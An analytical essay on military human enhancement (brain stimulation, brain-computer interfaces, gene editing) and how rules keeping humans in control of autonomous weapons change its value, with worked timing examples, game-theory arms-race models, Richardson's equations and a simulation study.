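A gain in one ability may also come at the expense of another. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, tested 27 rested American soldiers with the current running in each direction and with a sham. One direction improved some measures of attention but increased risk-taking, while the other worsened working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The study measured about a dozen outcomes, so one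 or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. Of the effects the researchers highlighted, the one on risk-taking was statistically the strongest, but it came from a one-minute test in which soldiers chose between some imaginary money now and more of it later. That test measures impatience about money, which doesn't necessarily predict recklessness in combat.

The usual side effects of stimulation are itching, tingling and sometimes a headache, with a small risk of skin burns. Eight of the 11 experiments that van der Groen and colleagues reviewed did not report side effects, and only one stimulated people repeatedly, so there is little evidence about what regular use would do to a soldier. American military use is still at the research stage. DARPA's RESTORE programme will test whether stimulation can make three hours of sleep restorative enough to keep performance up.

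### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity in the brain, and software turns it into commands for a machine or an estimate of the user's mental state. A headset picks up a blurred signal through the skull, while electrodes implanted in the brain get a clearer one but require surgery.

Brain implants can do a great deal for patients. The BBC's *The myth and reality of the super soldier* describes a mind-controlled exoskeleton that allowed a paralysed man to walk again. But a healthy soldier can already walk and can fly a drone by hand. An implant would have to outperform a joystick by enough to justify brain surgery, and there is no good evidence yet that one does.

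Current American work is more modest. A past DARPA programme explored interfaces that might help soldiers work with drones and computers. In January 2026 the US Air Force was paying $1.2 million for a study of headphones with built-in electrodes, made by Neurable, that might track service members' mental fitness (Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*). Such headphones could warn a commander that a pilot was exhausted but would not reduce the pilot's exhaustion.

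Implants would also create new weaknesses. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) warn in *Augmentation Nation*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that an enemy who hacked an implant might manipulate what a soldier perceives. They also ask what a commander could do with a recording that showed a soldier hesitating before firing. The army might use it to spot exhaustion, or to punish doubts that the soldier never acted on.

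### Gene editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place, which lets scientists remove or change a gene. In an adult, it has to reach enough cells in the right tissue to have an effect. Editing an embryo can change every cell in the body, and any children that person later had would inherit the change, but an army would have to wait about 18 years before the person was old enough to serve.

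Nobody has shown that gene editing makes a healthy person a better soldier. Davis and colleagues list traits armies might hope for, including disease resistance, tolerance of high altitude and less need for sleep. These could let a state send smaller forces with fewer supplies. But many useful traits depend on many genes, and one gene can have several effects. Christophe Galichet, a scientist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told the BBC that an edit that gave someone bigger muscles might also lead to cancer later.

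DARPA is looking at changes that might be easier to undo. In a research notice for a project called D-PECHE, it asks for ways to add or remove chemical marks on DNA, which can change what a gene does without altering its sequence. The notice, quoted in The Sociable's *DARPA 'D-PECHE' Looks to Epigenetic Modification for Human Cognitive Enhancement*, lists better cognitive performance as one possible use. The work would take place in test tubes and cell cultures. Another DARPA project aims to engineer red blood cells that sense harsh conditions and release helpful compounds. Both projects are a long way from a treatment an army could give its troops.

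### Why states hold back

A soldier's consent to enhancement is hard to trust, because the person offering the treatment may also control the soldier's next promotion. Refusing could also mean losing a place in a unit or on a mission. Julian Savulescu, an ethicist at Oxford, told the BBC that individuals would bear the risks of military enhancement but often would not benefit. The philosopher Patrick Lin added that commanders might send enhanced soldiers on more dangerous missions, so even a treatment that worked might not make them safer.

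International law sets few clear limits on how a state enhances its own soldiers. Davis and colleagues say that Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids medical procedures that a person's health does not require, even with consent. That reading seems too broad, because the article protects people who are in the enemy's power or have otherwise lost their liberty. It would forbid experiments on prisoners but does not clearly cover what a state does to its own soldiers. The United States has also not joined the protocol. No arms control treaty deals directly with enhancement, although states may have to review the legality of a device that controls a weapon, such as an interface for aiming and firing. Ordinary medical regulation probably does more to slow armies. In the United States, a new drug or implant must meet Food and Drug Administration rules that were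 not written for the battlefield.

The long-term risks depend on how permanent the change is. A pilot can stop taking modafinil, but a veteran with a brain implant may need repairs and medical care for decades. Davis and colleagues note that the United States has no clear policy on who would own such an implant, or whether the military could order its removal. Late side effects might also force experienced soldiers out, even though the treatment was meant to keep more of them fit for duty. Alliances could suffer too if voters in allied countries objected to their soldiers fighting alongside gene-edited troops.

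France has tried to set limits on enhancing its soldiers whatever its rivals do, while continuing research in case they accept no limits. In 2020 the defence ministry's ethics committee published an opinion that let work on "enhanced soldiers" go ahead within ethical boundaries. Two of its guidelines, which Davis and colleagues quote, tell the armed forces to prohibit any cognitive enhancement that would affect a soldier's free will in firing, and any enhancement that could lead a soldier to overstep military discipline. The rule on free will would be hard to apply, since a drug that makes a soldier calmer or more confident could easily affect a decision to shoot. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, defended the research by saying "Not everyone shares our scruples".

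NATO adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024, with principles for using them responsibly. The strategy is a political commitment among allies and does not bind China or Russia. Davis and colleagues want the United States and its allies to agree to prohibit specific practices, such as enhancing people without their consent and making genetic changes that soldiers' children would inherit.

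Doubtful benefits may restrain governments more than any of these rules. A state gives up almost nothing by declining a brain stimulator that fails in larger trials. If a rival showed that an implant or a genetic change gave its soldiers a large advantage, governments would face much greater pressure to loosen their ethical limits. Few have said what they would do in that case.

### What is known about China, the United States and Russia

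The best-known accusation against China came in December 2020 from John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had tested members of its army "in hope of developing soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities", but described no particular experiment. China called the article a "miscellany of lies". When the BBC asked whether Ratcliffe's successor, Avril Haines, agreed with him, her office said only that she had not commented and pointed to her general warnings about China.

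Ratcliffe's wording could cover things as different as brain stimulation and gene editing. In one trial that van der Groen and colleagues reviewed, researchers stimulated the brains of 29 young men from China's Air Force Medical University. The stimulation changed the men's brain signals but did not improve their performance. Both this trial and the US Army's experiment on 27 soldiers tested people in the hope of enhancing them. If Ratcliffe meant research of this kind, he was right, but the charge applies equally to the United States. No public evidence shows that China has edited soldiers' genes, if that is what he meant.

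Chinese military writings show serious interest in enhancing soldiers. *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology And Cognitive Enhancement in Future Warfare* (Wortzel, 2022) examines works including a 2017 book by Zhang Shibo, a retired general who used to run China's National Defense University. Zhang suggests that biotechnology and intelligent machines could together improve soldiers, through genetic engineering or by linking people to computers. The 2017 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard text for senior Chinese officers, calls biotechnology an emerging form of strategic power. These books show what influential officers think future wars might involve, but they don't show that an enhancement programme exists.

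Much of what Wortzel translates also reflects fear of the United States. Chinese authors accuse Americans of working on biological weapons, and Communist Party periodicals have suggested that Washington may also be working on human enhancement. Each side can therefore cite the other's suspicions as a reason to do more research, and Robert Work's remark about competitors could reinforce this cycle. Elsa Kania, who co-wrote a 2019 paper on the Chinese military's interest in gene editing, was sceptical of Ratcliffe's claim and told the BBC that China's ambitions went beyond what the technology could do.

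Davis and colleagues expect that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030, and they argue that looser ethical standards let it move faster. Most of their evidence about Chinese programmes is second-hand. They also cite the scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. He was not trying to enhance soldiers, and although the case reveals poor oversight, China had already banned such editing, and it sent him to prison.

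In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, warned that China was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology and called for at least $15 billion in American spending over five years. A strong biotechnology industry would help a state that decided to enhance its troops, but it would help just as much with medicines and crops, so China's progress in the field is weak evidence of what its army is doing.

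The most recent evidence comes from an aerospace medicine summit that the Air Force Medical University hosted in Xi'an in November 2026. Yang Liu of the university said that brief electrical stimulation between or after missions could quickly relieve pilots' mental fatigue (Global Times' *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026)). Speakers also presented non-invasive brain-computer interfaces and a training system that tracks pilots' eyes and stress levels. Global Times is a state newspaper, and its report didn't give trial results or the number of pilots treated. It is still good evidence that Chinese military doctors are openly working on stimulation for aircrew. The aim closely resembles that of DARPA's sleep programme, and nothing in the report involves implants or genes.

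The United States has the best-documented enhancement work of the three countries, mainly because it publishes the most. Its air force has approved modafinil, its army has tested brain stimulation on soldiers, and DARPA advertises for research on human cells. A Chinese analyst who quoted the D-PECHE notice, much as American analysts quote Zhang, would be wrong to conclude that genetically altered American soldiers were on the way. Davis and colleagues complain that the American effort is scattered across many agencies with no overall strategy, and that biotechnology received less than 4 percent of DARPA's budget in 2024.

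The evidence on Russia is thinnest. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that scientists might one day create a soldier who could fight without fear or pain, and warned that this could be worse than a nuclear bomb. Davis and colleagues accept that he may prefer international rules, but they also mention reports of a Russian brain-chip project and infer from the state's doping of athletes that it would tolerate coercive methods in its army. The doping shows that officials were willing to drug people for national advantage, but it doesn't establish what Russian soldiers are taking now. Davis and colleagues suggest that commanders in Ukraine might hand out drugs if they thought it would make their men fight harder. That is plausible given what armies did in the Second World War, but it is a guess about Russian behaviour.

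## How limits on autonomy change the value of enhancement

Two technologies are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) uses bread and butter as an example of complements, since people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. Autonomy and enhancement can be either. If a weapon chooses its own targets, a state gains nothing by speeding up the officer who used to choose them. But if an officer must still approve each attack while machines do the work before and after, the officer becomes the slowest part of the system, and a faster officer may be worth more than before.

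### A worked example

Suppose sensors take 2 seconds to find a target, a person takes 10 seconds to decide whether to attack it, and the weapon takes 3 seconds to fire. The table shows how the total time changes if a state enhances the person, lets a machine decide, or buys faster sensors and weapons. All the figures are illustrative. The assumption that enhancement cuts the decision from 10 seconds to 8 is generous, because known drugs mainly keep tired people alert.

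| Who decides | Sensing | Decision | Firing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human, slower equipment | 2 s | 10 s | 3 s | 15 s |
| Enhanced human, slower equipment | 2 s | 8 s | 3 s | 13 s |
| Machine, slower equipment | 2 s | 0.1 s | 3 s | 5.1 s |
| Ordinary human, faster equipment | 0.5 s | 10 s | 0.5 s | 11 s |
| Enhanced human, faster equipment | 0.5 s | 8 s | 0.5 s | 9 s |
| Machine, faster equipment | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.1 s |

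With the slower equipment, enhancement saves 13 percent of the total time, while letting the machine decide saves 66 percent. With the faster equipment, the human's decision takes up 91 percent of the total time, and the same enhancement saves 18 percent.

Enhancement saves two seconds in both cases, however, so the larger percentage does not by itself make it more valuable with the faster equipment. If the army needs to attack many targets one after another, enhancement is more valuable with the faster equipment, because it adds about 1.2 attacks a minute rather than 0.6. If the army has to meet a deadline, the value of enhancement depends on how much time there is. Against a missile that will hit in 10 seconds, enhancement helps only with the faster equipment, because it cuts the total from 11 seconds to 9. If the missile will take 14 seconds, the faster equipment is fast enough with an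 ordinary operator, and enhancement adds nothing. So even when a human must decide, better machines can make enhancement less valuable.

More accurate machines can also make autonomy and enhancement complements. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a product's quality is found by multiplying together the quality of each task that goes into it. Suppose that sensing and firing each work 80 percent of the time and the operator decides correctly 90 percent of the time. The attack then succeeds about 58 percent of the time, and raising the operator's accuracy to 95 percent adds about 3 percentage points. If machines raise sensing and firing to 95 percent each, the same improvement in the operator adds about 4.5 points.

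Faster equipment also makes it more tempting to remove the human. Letting the machine decide saves 66 percent of the time with the slower equipment but 90 percent with the faster. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of automation in ordinary workplaces, similarly finds that the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. When one machine senses and another fires, a person who approves attacks in between interrupts such a chain.

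### Why a rule on human control can favour enhancement

A state that is not allowed to remove humans from weapons decisions has to find another way to make those decisions faster, such as enhancing the people who make them. A treaty or national policy that keeps humans in the loop can therefore strengthen the case for enhancement, even if no one considered enhancement when drafting it.

Some American officials have already made a similar argument. In DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), the programme manager Al Emondi warned that AI, unmanned systems and cyber operations might make conflicts too fast for people to manage with current technology. He hoped that brain interfaces would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". DARPA funded six teams to develop interfaces that healthy troops could use without surgery, for tasks such as controlling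 swarms of drones. It also wanted to send signals into the brain, and two of the teams planned to place tiny particles inside the body. These features make the projects closer to enhancement than a headset that only reads brain signals, which would count as assistance.

James Christensen of the Air Force Research Laboratory took a similar view in 2017. He told Breaking Defense that humans would stay on the loop but would need new ways to give input because autonomous systems would decide so fast. He wanted weapons to respond to an operator's intentions as well as to hands on the controls. The research organisation RAND went further in 2020, suggesting that brain interfaces might be the only way for people to keep up if AI makes battles move faster than humans can decide. RAND left open whether people using the interfaces could still make meaningful decisions.

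Enhancement would do little to protect the rule if a rival ignored it. In the example, the enhanced human and the faster equipment need 9 seconds, while a rival's autonomous weapon needs 1.1. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that systems that need fewer human decisions will dominate for this reason. Enhancement makes more sense if the rival also keeps humans in the loop, since a two-second lead could then decide who fires first.

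The effect also depends on what the rule requires. With a human on the loop, the weapon doesn't wait for approval, so a faster supervisor has a better chance of stopping a bad attack but doesn't speed attacks up. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a third arrangement, in which a commander authorises certain actions in advance and the machine later carries them out at its own speed. Making the commander quicker would then have almost no value. But the weapon would still be autonomous in the same sense as Harpy, so this arrangement would not satisfy a government that wants someone to approve each attack.

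### The British and German case for augmentation

The most detailed official argument for improving the people in human-machine teams is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), which British planners wrote with the German armed forces' planning office. It presents the views of the two offices, not the official policy of either government.

The planners call people central to war and also its weakest link. Sensors now collect more data than commanders can process, events in one part of a war quickly affect the others, and some missiles will travel at about a mile a second. The planners still expect people to matter, because people cope better than machines with the unforeseen. In their view, the side that best combines people and machines will win future wars. They complain that work on human-machine teams has concentrated on the machines, and they call augmentation "the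 missing part of this puzzle".

In the short term, they would use sensors outside the skull to detect when headquarters staff are overloaded and to improve staff training. By 2050, they think brain interfaces might link staff officers to one another and to AI, and let one person direct far more unmanned systems. They want armed forces to start preparing now because waiting would let adversaries they expect to be less scrupulous take the initiative.

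This argument is weak because it relies on a very broad definition of "augmentation". The planners define it as any use of science and technology to improve human performance, which includes binoculars, night-vision goggles and better sleep. Under this definition, human-machine teams almost certainly need augmentation, because even a clearer screen could count, but that does not show that anyone needs to alter soldiers' brains. The planners focus mainly on technologies closer to the body, but they rate brain interfaces as immature and expect large, cheap gains from sleep and nutrition. They admit that they deliberately gave more weight to the opportunities for defence.

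Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) reports that the United States and China are field-testing brain-computer interfaces, but a field test doesn't necessarily show that an interface speeds up decisions about targets. Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025), a reply to the British and German study, found the military usefulness of laboratory results for exoskeletons "not yet convincing". Exoskeletons only assist the wearer and are much simpler than a device that feeds information into the brain.

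### Cheaper ways to help the operator

A better display could save as much time as a drug or implant. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr 2015) describes the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which shows pilots information wherever they look and lets them see the ground through the floor of the aircraft. If a display like this cut the decision in the example from 10 seconds to 5, an enhancement that made people a fifth faster would save one second instead of two, so displays and enhancement would be partial substitutes.

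Training is another option, and it can improve performance without changing anyone's biology. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, the US Navy and Air Force each lost one plane for every two they shot down. The air force then spent its money on better missiles and aircraft, while the navy set up its TOPGUN school to give pilots realistic practice. From 1970 to 1973, the navy shot down more than 12 planes for each one it lost, while the air force did not improve. The two services flew different aircraft and missions, so training may not explain the whole gap.

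An army can also add people. *War Elephants* (2024) warns that one soldier supervising three weapons is likely to become overloaded, and proposes that specialists run the AI while other soldiers supervise the weapons. In the example, a second ordinary operator would raise the number of targets the system could handle in a minute from 5.5 to 10.9, if the two share the fast sensors and weapons, while enhancing one operator would raise it only to 6.7. But extra operators don't help when there is too little time to decide about a single missile, because dividing the targets between two people doesn't make either of them decide faster.

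Extra staff also help with tiredness. In a US Air Force experiment that Herr describes, people watched a screen and judged whether small aircraft symbols were flying towards or away from each other. Their accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points for every 10 minutes after the first 10, reaching 85 percent by the end of the 40-minute task. Supervising a mostly reliable autonomous weapon could be just as monotonous. A wakefulness drug might help, but so might handing over to a colleague every 20 minutes.

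The case for enhancement is strongest where a second person cannot be added to share the work. The US Air Force has considered having a fighter pilot supervise up to five armed drones flying alongside. The pilot would also have to fly the jet and avoid being shot down, and might have only seconds to notice that a drone had mistaken an airliner for an enemy aircraft.

### Whether faster decisions are better ones

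In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark considers what an air force could do if the drones became too fast for this pilot to keep up with unaided. It could slow down the drones' AI, give up human control or enhance the pilot. Enemark thinks drugs would not be enough, because they take time to work and the pilot would need more than alertness. A brain interface might let the pilot step in sooner and save civilians.

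Enemark nevertheless opposes using a neural interface, for two reasons. A captured pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a drone, so the enemy could treat the prisoner as a continuing threat and kill them. This applies only to implants, and only if the enemy cannot jam the signal. More seriously, if the AI sends its conclusions directly into the pilot's brain, the pilot may no longer be able to tell them apart from their own thoughts, and would have no independent view from which to overrule the machine. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, similarly worries that soldiers' reasoning could move towards that of the algorithm.

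No existing interface can do this, so the danger is hypothetical. But people already trust machines too much, even without a link to the brain. Enemark thinks this automation bias probably explains why crews of the Patriot air-defence system failed to stop it from firing on friendly aircraft. Keeping humans in the loop has little point if they approve whatever the machine suggests, however quickly they do so. But Enemark's preferred policy, using only drones that an ordinary pilot can control, might mean accepting slower drones, which he concedes could clash with the need to act faster than the enemy.

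Goldfarb and Lindsay give another reason to doubt that operators need speed most. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth endangering the family next to it. AI makes prediction easier, so armies get more predictions and need more judgment to act on them.

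Autonomy replaces a person when a commander can specify the judgment in advance, because a machine can then apply it repeatedly. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this mostly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They expect human judgment to become more valuable on the battlefield, where data are often poor and the right choice depends on local circumstances. They recommend personnel with more education and technical skill, neither of which a stimulant provides.

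Their argument depends on people staying better than machines at judgment, and that could change. Herr used chess to show the value of combining people with computers, because such teams once beat the strongest computers playing alone. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds very little. War is much less orderly than chess, but if AI learned to assess a battlefield as well as an experienced officer, it would replace the officer's judgment too.

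### Nuclear decisions

The risks of speeding people up are greatest when they control nuclear weapons. According to *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (Favaro and Schwarz, 2022), the United States can launch a land-based missile within five minutes of the president's decision and a submarine-launched one within 15. Favaro and Schwarz imagine adding brain interfaces at three points: the president's military advisers might receive an AI's recommendations directly, launch crews might receive their codes through a network, or the officers who watch for an attack might receive warnings directly in their brains. They fear that each change would leave less time to notice a mistake.

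Their example of the third case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system wrongly reported American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm. According to Herr, he had three reasons: he thought the United States would not start a war with only a handful of missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the report, and he knew the new system might be faulty. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Favaro and Schwarz ask whether Petrov would have had the time, or even the inclination, to question the warning if it had arrived directly in his brain.

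Faster procedures do not have to mean less thought, though. An incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline, so if a government cut its launch procedure from five minutes to three, its leaders could use the other two minutes to check the warning. They might instead launch sooner. Favaro and Schwarz have good reason to worry about this, because people under pressure tend to defer to a machine's advice, but the outcome would depend on the procedures as well as the technology.

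Favaro and Schwarz also see possible benefits, the most convincing of which is making missile crews more reliable rather than faster. During long alerts, crews have reported hallucinations, slower movements and difficulty staying vigilant. Wearable sensors could detect these problems and alert a commander when someone needs a break. This would require only assistance and a relief crew.

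## Arms-race models and what they predict

Each state's best choice also depends on what its rival does. The simplest model has two states that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain or accelerate. Four numbers, called payoffs, measure how much a state values each outcome. T is what it gets if it alone accelerates, R if both restrain, P if both accelerate, and S if it alone restrains.

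### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell of the table, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A accelerates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by accelerating. If B accelerates, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by accelerating. Whatever B does, then, A does better by accelerating. The same is true for B, so both accelerate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever each state ranks accelerating alone (T) first, mutual restraint (R) second, mutual acceleration (P) third and restraining alone (S) last.

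Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would gain 2 by accelerating, so neither trust nor a promise would be enough to restrain it. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing cheating. States that expect to face the same choice many times may also hold back for fear of how the other would respond next time, but that fear does not apply in a single round.

### The stag hunt and the trust it requires

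The game changes if T falls to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. A lone lead might be worth this little if the rival could copy the weapon within weeks, or if allies strongly objected to it. A now restrains if B does, because it prefers 3 to 2, but still accelerates if B does, because it prefers 1 to 0. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave to catch a hare.

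A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. Call that probability p. Restraining gives A an average payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and accelerating gives it pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what A loses if it restrains and B doesn't, and R − T is what A gains by matching B's restraint. Both equal 1 here, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, and A should restrain if it thinks B is at least as likely to restrain as not. If falling behind were more dangerous, so that S was −2 instead of 0, A would need to be at least 75 percent sure that B would restrain. If instead getting ahead were less rewarding, so that T was 1.5 rather than 2, 40 percent would be enough.

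A stag hunt can still end in an arms race. If each state expects the other to accelerate, both accelerate, and neither can do better by changing course alone. But both would prefer mutual restraint and neither would want to cheat on it, so reassurance can prevent the race, which it cannot do in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

In a third game, chicken, a race is the worst outcome for both sides, perhaps because it brings a shared risk of disaster. If P were −1 and the other payoffs stayed the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival was certain to accelerate would do better to restrain itself. Each side therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will not back down.

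In deadlock, each state prefers a race to mutual restraint. If P were 3 and R were 1, both states would accelerate. An outsider could easily confuse this with a prisoner's dilemma, because the states behave the same way in both. The difference matters to diplomats because a verifiable treaty would benefit both states in a prisoner's dilemma but neither in deadlock.

### Which game fits autonomy and which fits enhancement

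Nobody can measure these payoffs directly, so the best evidence is what states do and what their officials say. For autonomous weapons, the payoffs probably depend on the weapon. Deadlock fits automatic missile defences such as Phalanx fairly well. A navy would probably rather both fleets could stop incoming missiles than neither, and countries have kept such systems since at least the 1980s.

Weapons that search a wide area for targets look more like a prisoner's dilemma. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre recalls Robert Work asking in 2016 how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly. Work was worried about getting S, the payoff for holding back while a rival builds. His question also suggests that he would have preferred that nobody build such weapons. Scharre, who led the team that wrote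 the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar point about senior American officers in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast. They usually say they want humans in the loop, he said, although official policy does not require it.

Governments' behavior at the UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 looks more like deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma. On the last day, the United States and Russia pressed for about 15 hours to change the draft rules on autonomous weapons, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. The draft lost a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack, and another that the weapons work predictably and safely. A state in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule that binds its rivals as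 well as itself, though it might still oppose the rule if it expected to obey while its rivals cheated. The talks are therefore evidence of deadlock but don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma.

Competition over weapons that target individual people might still be a stag hunt, because software that can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is worth less to the state that fields it. If the software improves, T (the payoff from arming while the other state holds back) will rise, and the same two states could be in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that depends mainly on trust would be easier to reach before that happens.

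The payoffs from enhancement vary even more widely. Germany's wartime limits on Pervitin, which was harming its own troops, fit a game sometimes called harmony, in which a state does better by holding back whether its rival also holds back (R > T) or not (S > P). Modafinil brings a small gain with few drawbacks and gives a rival little reason to worry.

A stag hunt seems the best guess for implants and genetic changes. Going first would be costly and the advantage is unproven, which keeps T low. But if they worked and its rival had them, a state would want them too, so P is probably greater than S. France's mix of ethical limits and continued research makes sense in such a game. However, p matters most here, and states know very little about each other's work on enhancement. If someone demonstrated an implant that gave soldiers a large advantage, T would rise above R, and even good information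 about the rival would no longer be enough to keep a state from pushing ahead.

### Richardson's equations

A government rarely makes one choice between restraint and acceleration. It sets a budget every year and adjusts it as its rival's forces grow. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described this process with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, usually measured as military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels are changing. For the first state, k measures how strongly it adds arms in response to its rival's, and a measures how much the burden of its existing arms slows its buildup. The last term, g, covers everything that would lead it to arm even if its rival had no arms, such as a territorial claim. For the second state, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

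If ab is greater than kl, the burden of arms outweighs the states' reactions to each other, and spending levels off. The first state's spending ends up at (bg + kh) / (ab − kl). If kl is greater than ab and both g and h are positive, each increase provokes a larger one and spending grows without limit. In the table below, both states start at $20 billion a year, and g and h are both 1. The only difference between the two cases is that the values for reaction and burden are swapped.

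| | k and l | a and b | ab and kl | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 > 0.04 | $14 billion | $11 billion |
| Unstable | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 < 0.09 | $72 billion | $212 billion |

In the stable case, each state's spending at first falls at a rate of $1 billion a year (0.2 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 + 1 = −1), then gradually approaches $10 billion. In the unstable case, it at first rises at a rate of $3 billion a year, and the increases get steadily larger.

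The condition depends on the product kl, so one state's weak reaction can offset the other's strong one. If k were 0.4 and l only 0.1, with a and b at 0.3, the first state would react twice as strongly as in the stable case, but kl would still be 0.04 and spending would still settle. Strong reactions can also drive spending down. If g and h were −1 in the unstable case, so that both states were inclined to disarm, spending would spiral upwards from any starting point above $10 billion and downwards from any point below it.

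The equations assume that states react mechanically, never think ahead, and know exactly what arms the other side has. But the United States doesn't know how much autonomy China is building into its weapons, so American planners would be reacting to an estimate of y. The equations also treat arms as a single quantity, whereas a state can compete in autonomous weapons with either more machines or better software.

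### Simulated races in autonomous weapons

In *Modelling a race for autonomy*, a master's thesis from the Dutch research institute TNO, Wilmes (2023) tried to fill some of these gaps. The model builds on a 1984 computer version of Richardson's equations and follows two fictional states for 30 years. The leading state begins with a larger economy and with more and better autonomous systems, but the rising state's economy grows faster. The leading state also has stricter ethical standards, which the model represents by giving each of its systems more operators with longer training.

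In the model Wilmes used, each state watches the other's systems, over- or underestimates them by around 25 percent, and decides how much of a lead it wants. Nobody knows the right values for reaction times, costs or growth rates, so Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times with different combinations of them. A run counted as an arms race if either state's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent within five years.

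About 40 percent of the runs produced a race, and both states raced in roughly four-fifths of those. Races were more common when both states reacted quickly to each other, as one would expect from Richardson's k and l. They were also more common when the rising state started far behind but improved its AI quickly.

Wilmes then compared ways to influence the race, running the model 1,000 times for each. In one group, both states accepted a cap on autonomy that let a computer carry out its proposals only after a human approved them. In the other, the leader hindered its rival by denying it advanced components and skilled researchers, cutting off its funding, or both. The winner was the state with the stronger autonomous force at the end, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness. The last column combines the other three to give the leader's chance of winning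 overall.

| Strategy | Runs with a race | Leader wins, if a race | Leader wins, if no race | Leader wins, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once a state reaches the limit | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Deny components and skills | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| Deny funding | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
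| Deny both | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

The cap pushed the states to compete in numbers, because a state that felt threatened could respond only by building more systems. Without the cap, it could have felt safe with fewer, better ones. Less autonomous systems also needed more operators, so part of the extra spending in these races went on recruitment.

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), a later version for NATO, suggests that limiting autonomy may therefore be counterproductive. Its own results show that this is too pessimistic. Wilmes and van Waas report races in 29 percent of runs with a cap, which matches the average of the three versions in the table and is well below 40 percent. The leader lost a larger share of races under a cap, but there were fewer races, and its overall chance of winning hardly changed. (The text of the thesis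 puts that chance at only about a third under a cap, which doesn't match its table.) A fairer conclusion is that limits on autonomy would work better alongside limits on numbers. Wilmes and van Waas doubt that states could agree on numbers, because armies can quickly adapt civilian drones.

Hindering the rival looks far more effective, but nearly all of the effect comes from cutting off its funding. Wilmes imagines the leader doing this by spreading stories about "killer robots" until the rival's public turned against the programme or other countries refused to supply it. Wilmes and van Waas acknowledge that this would be difficult against a government that censors its media. The model also assumes that hindering works and costs nothing. When the states hindered each other, the races disappeared and the leader won 97 percent of the time. But the model contains no trade or war, so a state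 could sabotage its rival without risking a conflict.

The 40 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance of a real arms race, because in about two-thirds of the simulated races at least one state ended up spending more than 46 percent of its economy on defence. The model also treats human control purely as a staffing cost. It gives the leader no benefit for avoiding mistakes, so the finding that stricter standards make a state lose follows partly from how Wilmes set up the model.

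### Is it really an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable states to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry, not domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25 percent. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

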